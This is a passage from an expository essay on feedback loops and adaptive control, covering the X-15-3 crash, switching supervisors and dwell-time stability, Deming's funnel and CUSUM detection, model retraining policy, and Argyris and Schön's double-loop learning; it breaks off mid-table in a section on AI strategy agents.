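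The MH-96 probably also made matters worse before the spin. Barshi and colleagues say that Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance and that the thrusters worked only intermittently. The MH-96 switched the thrusters on according to the level of its gain, so noise that lowered the gain could also have cut them out. If so, the controller responded too weakly during the climb and over the top, then too strongly in the dive.

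Adams's instruments contributed to the confusion. The main attitude instrument had a normal mode and the special tracking mode. After he took the left-hand stick, the instrument was in tracking mode, but his inputs fitted the normal mode. If he was reading it as though it were in normal mode, he could have been making sensible corrections to a quantity that the needle was not displaying. He had no reliable backup source of the same information at high altitude.

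The original investigators had put more weight on vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* presents it as the only explanation for Adams's failure to notice the drifting heading. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments. Faulty data and an instrument in the wrong mode could explain the same mistake, and both have better support in the record.

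### Would a better controller have saved it?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) concentrate on the control system. They analyse how its interaction with the aircraft might have led to the crash, then propose a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical basis for its stability. The approach comes from Dydek's thesis and the trio's earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, which describes the simulation in detail.

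They had no recorded data from the flight, so for that simulation they reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions and the order of events from the radio transcript. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated nose drifted to about 15° and stayed near there for a while, as in the accident, and the aircraft later went into a spin and a limit cycle. With the modern controller and the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed the planned flight almost as well as it had without the fault.

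This is good evidence that the MH-96 performed poorly after a sudden loss of control power, but weaker evidence about what happened to Adams. The accident record does not describe a tail surface losing four-fifths of its effect. The new controller's equations also assume that a faulty surface keeps working but delivers only a fraction of the commanded movement, which is a different problem from an electrical disturbance that corrupts measurements and interrupts the thrusters.

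The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Dydek left out the notch filter, which stopped the controller from shaking the aircraft's structure, because the simulated aircraft was rigid. The simulation therefore lacked one known source of the oscillation it was meant to explain. According to NASA, the real filter's delay had produced limit cycles during development, and engineers had to lower the range of gains to compensate.

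The simulation also replaced Adams with an automatic loop that followed the planned course and could not misread an instrument or forget a switch. Dydek and colleagues nevertheless concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. The simulation cannot support this conclusion, because even a controller that follows its commands perfectly will turn the aircraft the wrong way if the pilot commands it to.

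*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data to examine the electrical, control and instrument failures together, including their effect on Adams's decisions. Its analysis fits the sequence of events better than that of Dydek and colleagues, because it accounts for the three minutes before the limit cycle as well as the last 17 seconds. Both teams conclude that the MH-96 could not handle the conditions it met, but they differ on the remedy. Dydek and colleagues would replace the controller with one that can adapt further, while the NASA team's findings also suggest a role for the people who could have stopped relying on the MH-96.

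### Switching off or turning back

Adams and ground control each had one such opportunity. Adams could have disengaged the MH-96, as procedure required when he changed to the left-hand stick. Barshi and colleagues judge that he forgot, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Ground control could have aborted the mission when the signs of malfunction were clear. Barshi and colleagues think this would very likely have made the flight recoverable.

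Disengaging the MH-96 would have changed the method of control while Adams still tried to fly the planned mission. Aborting would have been a different kind of escalation, giving up the experiments for the more important goal of getting the pilot and aircraft home. Ground control did neither, and was still giving instructions about the experiment after the spin had started.

Disengaging was also risky because it removed damping from an aircraft that was hard to fly at high speed. NASA had found that, with normal piloting, one early configuration was uncontrollable without damping at about three times the speed of sound if the nose was more than 10° above the airflow. Removing the lower part of the rudder had since made the aircraft easier to control without damping. Even so, the sensible time to disengage was 10:33:05, before the spin. Barshi and colleagues' judgement is about that moment,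 and it doesn't imply that switching off the MH-96 later, in the dive, would have saved the aircraft.

By 10:33:05 Adams's workload was extremely high, so it was a poor time to rely on his memory. The people on the ground had more attention to spare, but their radar could show only whether the aircraft was following its planned path, not where its nose was pointing. In very thin air, an aircraft can travel sideways along the right path. Popular Science reports that after the accident NASA installed an attitude indicator in the control room, and that the investigators recommended adding a heading indicator there and screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

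The MH-96's success at tuning may also have made it harder to recognise when tuning was no longer enough. According to NASA, pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed, because duplicate circuits and automatic gain adjustments compensated. They also did not feel the usual change in the aircraft's balance when they lowered the landing gear or flaps, and they were uneasy about losing such cues. An inner loop that masks every small fault can leave its supervisor with little warning before a fault the loop can't handle. Displaying measures of how much the controller is compensating, such as its gain and how close the control surfaces are to their limits, would restore some of that warning.

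Despite the accident, the adaptive control component of NASA's Space Launch System, a large rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. VanZwieten (2017) describes the component as modifying the response of a conventional controller whose gains follow a preset schedule. In tests it made the system more robust without degrading performance under the conditions the rocket was designed for. Engineers are cautious because, for many adaptive methods, they either cannot analyse the stability of a realistic model or cannot reconcile the analysis with flight certification standards, according to Orr and VanZwieten's *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*. A proof of stability for a simplified aircraft does not remove that difficulty.

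### Choosing among several controllers

Another approach is to prepare several controllers and let an automatic supervisor choose among them. Each controller has its own inner loop, and the supervisor acts as the outer loop. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse compare such supervisors with controllers that tune their settings continuously in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*.

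Ashby's example of reversed ailerons shows a weakness of continuous tuning. Suppose an aircraft's roll x changes according to dx/dt = x + bu, where u is the command to the ailerons and b is +1 if they are connected correctly and −1 if they are reversed. A controller with the correct value of b can apply u = −2x/b, which gives dx/dt = −x, so the roll dies away. If the controller uses b = +1 when b is really −1, the same rule gives dx/dt = 3x, and the roll grows.

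A controller that adjusts its estimate of b continuously must pass through zero on the way from +1 to −1. When the estimate is 0.01, the rule gives u = −200x, a huge command in the wrong direction. At zero, the rule divides by zero, and according to the estimate no command would have any effect. Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, identifies such points, where the estimated model can no longer be stabilised, as a difficulty for adaptive control. A supervisor with two controllers, u = −2x and u = +2x, can switch directly from one to the other without using the values in between.

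The supervisor can choose a controller without trying each one in turn. In a common design, it runs one model of the aircraft for each controller, adds up the squared errors in each model's predictions, and uses the controller whose model has the smallest total. Suppose x is 1 and the current controller sets u to −2. The model with correct connections predicts that dx/dt is −1, and the model with reversed connections predicts 3. If the measured value is 3, the first model's squared error is 16 and the second's is 0. The supervisor can then switch to the right controller almost at once, whereas the homeostat went through three bad settings before it found a good one.

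It can do so because the designer anticipated reversed ailerons and supplied a model for them, whereas the homeostat did not need its designer to anticipate the fault. If none of the supervisor's models matches the true fault, or if electrical noise has corrupted the measurements, the model with the smallest error may still describe the aircraft poorly.

### When good controllers fail together

When two models predict almost equally well, a little measurement noise can repeatedly change which one is more accurate. The supervisor may then switch rapidly between their controllers, which engineers call *chattering*. Chattering can make a system unstable even if each controller would be stable on its own.

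An invented example with two controllers, A and B, shows how. In each step, A removes all of an aircraft's roll error but turns every degree of yaw error (the nose pointing left or right of where it should) into two degrees of roll. B removes all the yaw error but turns every degree of roll into two degrees of yaw. Either controller eliminates both errors if it runs for two steps in a row. If B starts with 1° of roll, the first step leaves 2° of yaw and the second leaves no error. But if the supervisor alternates between them, starting with B, the 1° of roll becomes 2° of yaw, then 4° of roll, then 8° of yaw. The error doubles at every step because the supervisor always switches one step before the current controller would have removed it.

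One remedy is *hysteresis*, a rule under which the supervisor keeps the current controller until a rival's error is lower by a clear margin. With a margin of 10% and a rival whose error is 9.8, the supervisor would switch only when the current model's error passed 10.78. Because this margin is a proportion, it works the same way for large and tiny errors. A fixed margin of 1 would block every switch once all the errors had fallen below 1. Hespanha and Morse show in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that a scale-independent hysteresis rule can keep switching slow on average.

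The supervisor can instead keep each controller in place for a minimum period, its *dwell time*, before switching again. In the example above, a dwell time of two steps is enough. This is a formal version of the delay between trials that Ashby built into the homeostat, and it has the same drawback. Hespanha et al. (2003) warn that the current controller's performance may become unacceptable before the rule allows a switch, and that in some nonlinear systems the state can become infinite in a finite time. For example, if dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1, x becomes infinite after one second, before a two-second dwell time would end.

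### How long the average interval must be

Hespanha and Morse's alternative is to limit how often the supervisor switches on average. Two switches may come close together if longer intervals make up for them. If N is the number of switches in any period of length T, the rule requires

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

where τ is the *average dwell time* and N₀ allows for short bursts. The textbook chapter *Stabilization of Switched Linear Systems with Stable Subsystems* calls N₀ the "chatter bound". With τ = 5 seconds and N₀ = 3, a supervisor may switch at most 15 times in a minute, but some of those switches may follow one another almost immediately.

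To find how large τ must be, we give each controller an energy function V, a number that is zero when the system is exactly where it should be and grows as the system moves away. V need not be physical energy. We assume that while a controller is in charge, its V decays at a rate of at least λ, so that after t seconds it is at most exp(−λt) times its starting value. Each controller has its own V, so the value may jump when the supervisor switches controllers, even though the aircraft has not moved. We assume that each switch multiplies V by at most μ.

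After T seconds and N switches, the decay has multiplied V by at most exp(−λT) and the jumps by at most μ multiplied by itself N times. Putting in the limit on N gives

V(T) ≤ μ^N₀ × exp[((ln μ)/τ − λ)T] × V(0).

The right-hand side shrinks over time if the average interval τ is greater than (ln μ)/λ. For example, if μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, τ must be longer than (ln 4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds.

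At that interval, V falls to a quarter of its value between switches, but each switch can multiply it by four, so V may not decrease overall. With a switch every four seconds, V falls to at most 54% of its value in each cycle, and after ten cycles it is less than one four-hundredth of its original value. With a switch every two seconds, the bound on V grows by 47% in each cycle and is about 48 times its original size after ten. The condition guarantees stability only above 2.8 seconds, but the real system might still be stable at two seconds because the jumps may be smaller than the worst case.

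The size of the burst matters too. With N₀ = 3 and μ = 4, the factor μ^N₀ is 64, so the bound allows V to grow 64-fold before it starts to fall. If V measures the square of the deviation, the deviation could grow eightfold. An engineer would call this system stable because the deviation eventually disappears, but an aircraft that breaks at five times its normal load would break before then. For a system with essential variables, the designer has to limit the bursts as well as the average.

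A rule that limits only the average interval between switches is also weaker than one that sets a strict minimum. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a bound guarantees stability if every interval exceeds it, but not if only the average does. A designer who has tested a system with evenly spaced switches therefore can't assume that it will tolerate the same number in bursts. The calculation above avoids this problem because it assumes that every switch in a burst has its worst-case effect.

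The calculation assumes that λ and μ hold for every controller and every possible switch, and that no outside disturbance keeps adding energy. Most importantly, it assumes that every controller in the set would stabilise the actual system if used alone. If one would not, V grows while that controller is in use, and waiting longer to switch lets V grow further. Researchers have extended the theory to sets that include some destabilising controllers by limiting how long those controllers are in use. Suppose that in the example a bad controller makes V grow at 0.5 per second and is in use for a quarter of the time. The net rate of decay is then 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.25 per second, and the average interval required doubles to about 5.5 seconds. If the bad controller is in use for half the time, the growth cancels the decay and no interval is long enough.

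The homeostat's random settings do not meet the main assumption, since many of them drive the magnets outwards. A designer who chooses the controllers in advance can check each one against the conditions the system is likely to meet. But a fault such as the arcing in the X-15-3 can change those conditions in flight, and a controller that passed the check may no longer stabilise the aircraft. If the supervisor has just switched to that controller, a dwell-time rule will keep it active until the dwell time ends.

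## Deming's funnel and the test for a real change

Hysteresis and dwell times keep measurement noise from causing needless switches between controllers. Noise can also cause needless corrections in an inner loop, as the statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated with a marble and a funnel. An operator who moves the funnel to correct every miss does worse than one who never touches it.

### Four rules for moving the funnel

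*Tampering Dynamics*, by Georgantzas and Orsini, describes a funnel on a stand above a sheet of gridded paper marked with a target. A marble dropped through the funnel rolls to a stop, and someone marks the spot. Friction and small differences in the fall scatter the marks around the target. Before the next drop, the operator may move the funnel according to one of four rules. Deming credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, a statistician at the Nashua Corporation.

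We can compare the rules along a single line, with the target at zero. Let fₜ be the funnel's position at drop t, eₜ the random error, and xₜ = fₜ + eₜ the point where the marble stops. The errors are independent, with mean zero and variance s² (the average squared error). If the operator leaves the funnel over the target, then xₜ = eₜ and the stopping points also have variance s².

A conscientious operator might instead move the funnel from its current position to compensate for the last miss. If the marble stops 2 cm to the right, the funnel moves 2 cm to the left, so fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − xₜ. Since xₜ = fₜ + eₜ, this leaves fₜ₊₁ = −eₜ, and the next marble stops at

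xₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁ − eₜ.

The variances of independent errors add even when one error is subtracted from the other, so the variance is now 2s². An invented run of six drops shows the effect. Distances are in centimetres, and positive numbers are to the right.

| Drop | Funnel position | Random error | Marble stops at | Operator then moves funnel by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
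| 3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | +3 |
| 4 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 | |

If the funnel had stayed over the target, the marble would have stopped at the distances in the error column, whose squares add up to 12. The squares of the actual distances add up to 23. The funnel was already in the right place, so each correction only carried the last error into the next drop. Georgantzas and Orsini compare this to people who walk into a conference room, feel hot or cold, and reset the thermostat because of that one impression.

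The operator could also measure the correction from the target, placing the funnel 2 cm left of the target after the marble lands 2 cm right of it. Then xₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁ − xₜ. The marble tends to land on alternate sides of the target, and the variance after n drops is ns². The typical size of the swings therefore grows with the square root of n. It reaches ten times the size of a single error after 100 drops and takes another 300 to double. Georgantzas and Orsini liken this to an arms race and describe the swings as accelerating, but by this equation their growth slows.

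Under the remaining rule, the operator sets the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped, so xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + eₜ₊₁. This is a random walk. Its variance is again ns², but the marble wanders off instead of swinging from side to side. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) gives the example of matching each product's colour to the previous product rather than to the original. Goal drift in a coding agent can happen the same way if the agent checks each edit against the last edit instead of the specification.

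### Common and special causes

Deming's explanation drew on Walter Shewhart of the Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) separated variation due to chance from variation with an assignable cause. Deming attributed the first to common causes and the second to special causes. In *Quality Control Charts*, Shewhart lists humidity, temperature, wear and the condition of the workers among the things that fluctuate however carefully a manufacturer defines the procedure. These are common causes because they are part of the process itself. A special cause is something unusual, such as a broken part or a bad batch of material.

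Anyone watching the results can mistake a common cause for a special one, or the reverse, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Shewhart's compromise was the control chart, which plots results against two limits, usually set three standard deviations above and below the average. A result outside the limits is a reason to look for a special cause.

In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, Shraim (2018) tried this with students and a catapult. The students first launched a ball repeatedly without adjusting anything, and the control limits were 11.1 inches apart. One launch fell below the lower limit, which Shraim attributed to slippage. When the students had to hit a target at 80 inches and could adjust the catapult, the limits widened to 28.1 inches apart.

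Compensating fully for each miss explains only part of this increase. The limits depend on the average jump between consecutive launches, which full compensation makes √3 (about 1.7) times as large. The students' limits were 2.5 times as wide, presumably because they were changing several settings without knowing exactly what each would do.

For a third round, the students held the catapult steady, released it the same way each time and stopped aiming at a target. The limits narrowed to 8.9 inches, though Shraim concedes that practice may have helped. These changes reduced s, which aiming cannot do. *Shewhart's Charts and the Probability Approach* (1996) quotes Shewhart as saying that a process with only chance variation has roughly reached the limit of what a manufacturer can economically achieve without changing a major part of it, such as the materials or the design. Deming likewise wrote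 in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that fewer defects can then come only from a change in the system, not from the worker's efforts.

If the spread is acceptable, the operator should leave the process alone, and if it isn't, somebody should redesign the process. Adjusting after each result is wrong in both cases, because the last error doesn't help predict the next. An outer loop can't rely on alarms alone, because a process that has always been too variable may never produce an unusual result. Its supervisor also has to compare the ordinary spread with what the goals require.

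The argument depends on the errors being independent. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that active control rarely increases variance in continuous process industries, which have used it with excellent results for decades. When a process drifts, the last miss helps predict the next.

Suppose the marble's average landing point shifts between drops by a small random step with variance 0.01s². If the funnel is left alone, the variance reaches about 3s² after 200 drops and keeps rising. Moving the funnel from its current position to offset each miss in full holds the variance at 2.01s², and offsetting only a tenth of each miss holds it at about 1.11s². The best fraction to correct is zero for a stable process and small for one that drifts slowly.

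### Adding up small deviations

A control chart with limits at three standard deviations detects large changes quickly but is slow to detect small, lasting ones, because it judges each result separately. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds the deviations together. Let x be a result's distance above the normal average, in standard deviations. After each result, the test updates a running total,

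S = max(0, S + x − k),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The total starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a long run of low results can't hide a later rise. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the test is meant to find. For a given rate of false alarms, this choice detects that shift fastest on average.

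With k = 0.5, S tends to lose half a unit per sample while the average is unchanged, so it keeps returning to zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, S gains half a unit per sample and needs about ten samples to reach h = 5. A second total, with −x in place of x, detects falls. Tables from the software company SAS give the average number of samples before an alarm when both totals run together with k = 0.5.

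| Threshold h | No change (false alarm) | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 17.2 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 168 | 26.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 51.3 | 12.4 |

Raising h by one delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by two samples and nearly triples the average time between false alarms. The textbook average of 465 samples for h = 5 applies when both totals are used, and the average is 931 if only the total that detects rises is used. False alarms come at irregular intervals, so even with an average of 465, the chance of at least one in the first hundred samples is about one in five.

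The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculates that Shewhart's three-standard-deviation limits give a false alarm every 370 samples on average and take an average of 44 samples to detect the same one-standard-deviation shift. They detect a three-standard-deviation shift slightly faster than CUSUM, in 2.0 samples on average against 2.6. The chapter notes that manufacturers often run both.

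When a process restarts after a repair, the total can also start at h/2 to detect a failed repair sooner. With h = 5, this cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 samples to 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 samples to 430.

### What an alarm leaves open

In the chapter's worked example, a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 shifts to a mean of about 56.5 after seven results. CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth result. A formula then estimates the new mean as 55.19, so an automated controller would lower the process by 5.19. The alarm was correct, and changing a parameter was enough. But a worn machine that no setting could correct might have produced the same twelve results. A CUSUM alarm is evidence that the average has changed, but it doesn't show what caused the change or whether tuning can correct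 it.

An agent gets better evidence by waiting until the inner loop has had time to settle. Suppose a disturbance pushes a measurement 8 units off target, and at each step the inner loop halves the error it can correct. If tuning can correct all of it, the errors run 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25. If tuning can't correct 2 of the units, they run 8, 5, 3.5, 2.75, 2.4, 2.2, and level off at 2. An alarm at the start would be the same in both cases, but after five steps the difference is clear.

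Noise makes the leftover error take longer to detect. If the readings have a standard deviation of 2, the error is a shift of one standard deviation, and a CUSUM test that starts after the loop has settled will need about ten more samples to find it. An error that persists this long is good evidence that the current loop cannot remove it, but the wait has the same drawback as a dwell time.

### When to retrain a deployed model

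Companies face this decision when a machine-learning model in daily use starts to make more mistakes because the world has changed since its training. A change detector can find the increase in errors, but retraining costs money and may not be worth it. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare the two costs through the ratio

α = c/(eN),

where c is the cost of retraining, e the cost of one wrong prediction, and N the number of predictions in each period. Retraining pays if the expected reductions in the error rate, added up over the periods in which the new model will serve, come to more than α. If a new model would be ten percentage points more accurate for eight periods, the total is 0.8. That justifies retraining when α is 0.1 but not when it is 0.9.

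Regol and colleagues tested several methods on Australian electricity data, with the cost of retraining, α, set at 0.9 or 0.1. ADWIN, which looks for a statistical change between older and newer data, led to one retraining on average at either cost because it ignores α. With hindsight, the best average number of retrainings was zero when α was 0.9 and 5.6 when it was 0.1. A method that forecast future accuracy and weighed it against the cost retrained an average of 0.1 times at the higher cost and 2.5 times at the lower one, and had a lower total cost than ADWIN in both cases.

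In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations that limited the number of retrainings and imposed a delay before each new model took over. In the main set, a simple linear classifier processed 10,000 examples, and the rule that determined the right answers changed halfway through. The limit was 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the delay ranged from 11 to 520 examples, with further runs outside that range. Dasari compared four policies: retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining when the error rate over the last 200 examples passed 27%, retraining when ADWIN detected a change in the errors, and never retraining.

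In some runs, the model also adjusted its weights slightly after every example. Accuracy after the change was then about 77% under all four policies, including never retraining. The small adjustments in this inner loop kept the error rate steady, so ADWIN seldom raised an alarm and there was little persistent error for retraining to remove.

When Dasari froze the model between retrainings, the policies differed widely. The table gives accuracy after the change.

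| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Repeated switching between two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above 27% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule was clearly best for abrupt and gradual changes, and had the highest average accuracy on two real datasets, one on network intrusions and one on loan defaults. The error threshold led under repeated switching, but its lead was not statistically significant.

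The error threshold did badly because it used up its retraining budget too early. With short delays, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before an abrupt change, which was the entire average budget, and none afterwards. The normal error rate was about 24%, and the average of 200 independent results at that rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so chance would put it above 27% roughly one time in seven. The policy retrained in response to common causes as if they were special ones, much like the operator who moves the funnel after every drop.

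With longer delays, the policy's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as the fixed schedule's. The policy could not start a new retraining while another was in progress, so the delay happened to enforce a minimum interval between retrainings and saved some of the budget for later. Dasari recommends a fixed schedule as the default for frozen models, but this result suggests that an alarm with a better threshold and a minimum interval might do as well.

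Detecting a change also doesn't show that it matters. While selecting data, Dasari examined a set of online payments in which 190 of 428 input features had shifted significantly between the earlier and later halves, but the model's performance did not consistently fall. Retraining the model would have used up budget for little or no gain.

Dasari's simulations supplied the right answer immediately after each prediction, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Until the answers arrive, neither small adjustments nor an error alarm can respond to the change.

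Retraining in these simulations was only a slower kind of tuning, because every new model was still a linear classifier with new weights. If the rule had changed to one that no linear classifier could represent, only a different kind of model could have removed the error that remained after small adjustments and full retraining.

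## Argyris and Schön on firms that do not question their rules

An alarm such as CUSUM is useful only if the errors reach someone who can act on them. In a firm, managers usually report errors to their superiors in writing, and they may have reasons to make the errors look smaller. Argyris and Schön thought that such habits stop firms from questioning their own rules.

### A loss that lower managers saw coming

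Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, recalls a case in which managers at all levels "rounded out" the sentences in their reports to avoid upsetting the people at the top too much and to cover themselves. This resulted in a multimillion-dollar error that led to the closure of major facilities. Lower-level managers had known about the error, and could have predicted its consequences, several years before the crisis.

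Small changes at each level of management can have this effect. Suppose a plant expects to lose $10 million on a product, and each of four levels of management passes on a figure 20% lower than the one it received. Top management then sees an expected loss of about $4.1 million. If it reviews a product only when the expected loss exceeds $5 million, it will not review this one.

Each manager corrects an error, in a sense, by softening a draft that looks likely to cause trouble, and the trouble doesn't come. This is successful single-loop learning by the manager's own standard, but it removes the signal that would have led top management to question the product. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, Argyris describes failure as what forces people to reflect on their assumptions, and managers whose small repairs keep working seldom experience it.

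In another text from 1982, Argyris objects to adding more checks as a remedy. Quality-control departments are themselves small organisations, he argues, and they soon have quality-control problems of their own, which they try to correct with the same management theory as everyone else.

### What executives advise and what they do

To study the reasoning behind such behaviour, Argyris gave groups of executives a short case. Y, a senior executive, has to tell X, an older officer, that X's work has been below standard for five years. X thinks the firm is to blame. The executives read several of Y's remarks, including "You seem to be carrying a chip on your shoulder." They then judged how well Y had done, gave Y advice, and wrote out the conversation they would have if Y asked for their opinion. In a separate column, they wrote the thoughts they would keep to themselves.

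One group consisted of the 15 most senior officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation, including its chief executive. They found Y blunt and insensitive, and thought that Y had made X too defensive to learn anything. In their own scripts, five of them told Y so directly. One began, "To tell the truth, I don't think you accomplished what you wanted to." The other ten started with leading questions, hoping Y would see the mistake. All 15 had judged Y in advance and kept control of the conversation, though they had advised Y not to do this to X.

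When Argyris pointed this out, the executives were surprised, and a few tried to prove him wrong. Then one said that none of them would tell Y what they had written, and another added that they were "too smart to say what we think". These remarks reveal more than the scripts because they suggest how the executives would handle the same information in their own company.

Argyris reports the same result from 27 groups totaling just under 1,000 people of different ages, positions and cultures. The consistency is impressive, but the exercise encouraged the result. The instructions told the executives to evaluate Y, so they could hardly avoid being evaluative. Y, unlike X, had also asked for an opinion. Y's reactions were imagined, so the scripts cannot show how a real colleague would have responded. Argyris did invite readers whose answers differed to mail them in, to help find gaps in the research.

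### Why the problem becomes undiscussable

Argyris and Schön explained the gap between advice and behaviour by distinguishing two sets of rules. A person's *espoused theory* consists of the rules they claim to follow, while their *theory-in-use* consists of the rules an observer could infer from what they do. The executives espoused listening, but their theory-in-use was to stay in control. People often spot this gap more easily in others than in themselves.

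Caceres Auqui and Furlan (2023), in *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts*, summarise the two kinds of theory-in-use that Argyris and Schön described. People who follow *Model I* try to control the situation, win, hide negative feelings and appear rational. They keep their reasoning private, so nobody can test it. People who follow *Model II* try to obtain valid information, leave others free to make informed choices, and share control of the task. An executive using Model II might tell Y which remark seemed likely to make X defensive, explain why, and ask what Y had seen that suggested otherwise.

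Argyris and Schön found that most people espouse Model II, while nearly everyone they studied acted on Model I. In an organisation, Model I produces *defensive routines*, which are policies, practices or actions, such as rounding out reports, that protect people from embarrassment or threat but also prevent learning.

Such routines are hard to remove because they also discourage people from exposing them. A manager who wants to tell top management that colleagues soften bad news has to deliver bad news about those colleagues. The softening then becomes as undiscussable as the failing product. According to Argyris, the routines remain even when the people are replaced.

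### How much evidence there is

Argyris and Schön based their interventions mainly on direct observation. They watched people at work, interviewed them, and showed them where their words and actions differed. Participants then wrote two-column cases like the one about X and Y and practised new behaviour until it became routine. Argyris distrusted questionnaires because people answer them with their espoused theories.

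Caceres Auqui and Furlan reviewed 128 studies published between 1974 and 2021, of which 45 mainly tried to measure double-loop learning. More than half of these 45 relied on surveys alone, and about 90% relied mainly on surveys, interviews, reports or other text. By Argyris's standard, when employees say in a survey that they question their assumptions, their answers are evidence only of what they espouse.

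Several studies in the review looked for double-loop learning in practice and found little. Mazur and colleagues recorded 504 instances of improvement behaviour among employees using a standard method for continuous improvement, and classed only 26 (5%) as double-loop. Another team reviewed 35 papers on hospital incident-reporting systems, and 33 described only single-loop learning. When researchers adapted the Israeli Air Force's debriefings for surgical teams, the teams' learning was also largely single-loop. Witherspoon, however, reported that coaching helped leaders change how they thought and acted in important situations.

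This rarity supports Argyris and Schön's diagnosis, since they expected Model I to hinder rule changes, but it is discouraging for their remedy. Even the support for the diagnosis depends on how many of the 504 problems required a rule change, which these counts don't show. If only 26 did, the employees did very well, but if 200 did, they did badly.

Lipshitz (2000), in *Chic, Mystique, and Misconception*, examined how other writers cite Argyris and Schön. Most cited the work to support their own arguments, without following or criticising it ("chic"). Lipshitz attributes this to the pair's focus on attractive but hard-to-achieve aspects of organisational learning ("mystique"), which leads readers to miss more practical lessons ("misconception"). Lipshitz also observes that Argyris and Schön describe partial successes in detail but give no step-by-step procedure for getting from Model I to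 Model II.

Caceres Auqui and Furlan, who want to revive the idea, reply that researchers have often misdefined it. The original definition requires a change in both thinking and behaviour, but ten of the 24 studies that dealt mainly with the concept left out one or the other. They add that interventions often fail because their designers neglect the context, including how long people need (18 to 24 months in some programmes) and how complex their tasks are. This is plausible, but unless researchers state the necessary conditions in advance, they can blame the context for any failure.

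Another defence is that the work is partly a proposal, so it isn't refuted just because few firms do what it recommends. *Descriptive and normative research on organizational learning* (2001) separates research into how organisations learn from research into how they could learn better. Supporters of the proposal still have to show that firms that adopt it do better, which is difficult when researchers don't agree on how to tell whether a firm has adopted it.

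Some writers have added a further level, "triple-loop learning", but define it in different ways. Tosey, Visser and Saunders (2012), in *The origins and conceptualizations of ‘triple-loop’ learning*, found that these definitions lack support from empirical research, and warned against an uncritical preference for "higher levels" of learning. Argyris and Schön describe a third kind of inquiry, in which an organisation improves its ability to do single- and double-loop learning. A firm might do this by letting plant managers report losses straight to the board. That could be useful without being a higher form of learning. If the plant's only problem is a badly set machine, resetting the machine is enough.

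### When there is no error to report

The managers who rounded out their reports knew that something was wrong. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) describes how a firm could keep an inferior strategy without anyone knowing, because its results always match its forecasts. The paper uses a mathematical model of firms that leave strategy entirely to AI agents, not observations of real firms. Neshenko and Ryall know of no AI system that yet does all of a firm's strategy work.

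In the model, each firm's agent has a finite catalogue of possible business models, which may contain trillions of entries. In every period, the agent forecasts the results of each entry over a fixed number of future periods and chooses the one with the highest expected value. It then observes the results of that choice, but not what the other entries would have produced, and updates its forecasts using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

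Neshenko and Ryall prove that, under their assumptions, the agents almost surely reach a point after which each agent chooses the best option according to its own forecasts, and its forecasts for the path it is following are as accurate as we care to specify. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The forecasts for untried options may still be badly wrong, because no result ever contradicts them.

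In their example, two firms sell the same product. The market price is 100 minus the firms' combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. The agents record the correct price 90% of the time, and otherwise record one of five wrong prices, each equally likely.

At the start, each agent has a count for every price it might see at each level of output. For 22.5 units, the counts are 10 for each of the two highest prices and 1 for each of the other four, or 24 in total. After n periods at this output, the agent's probability for a price P is

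(starting count for P + number of times P has occurred) / (24 + n).

Only the counts for the chosen output change. The last column of the table is the average profit one firm would record if its rival kept producing 22.5 units, calculated from the example's prices and error rates.

| Output | Forecast profit at the start | Forecast after many periods | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 959 | 959 |
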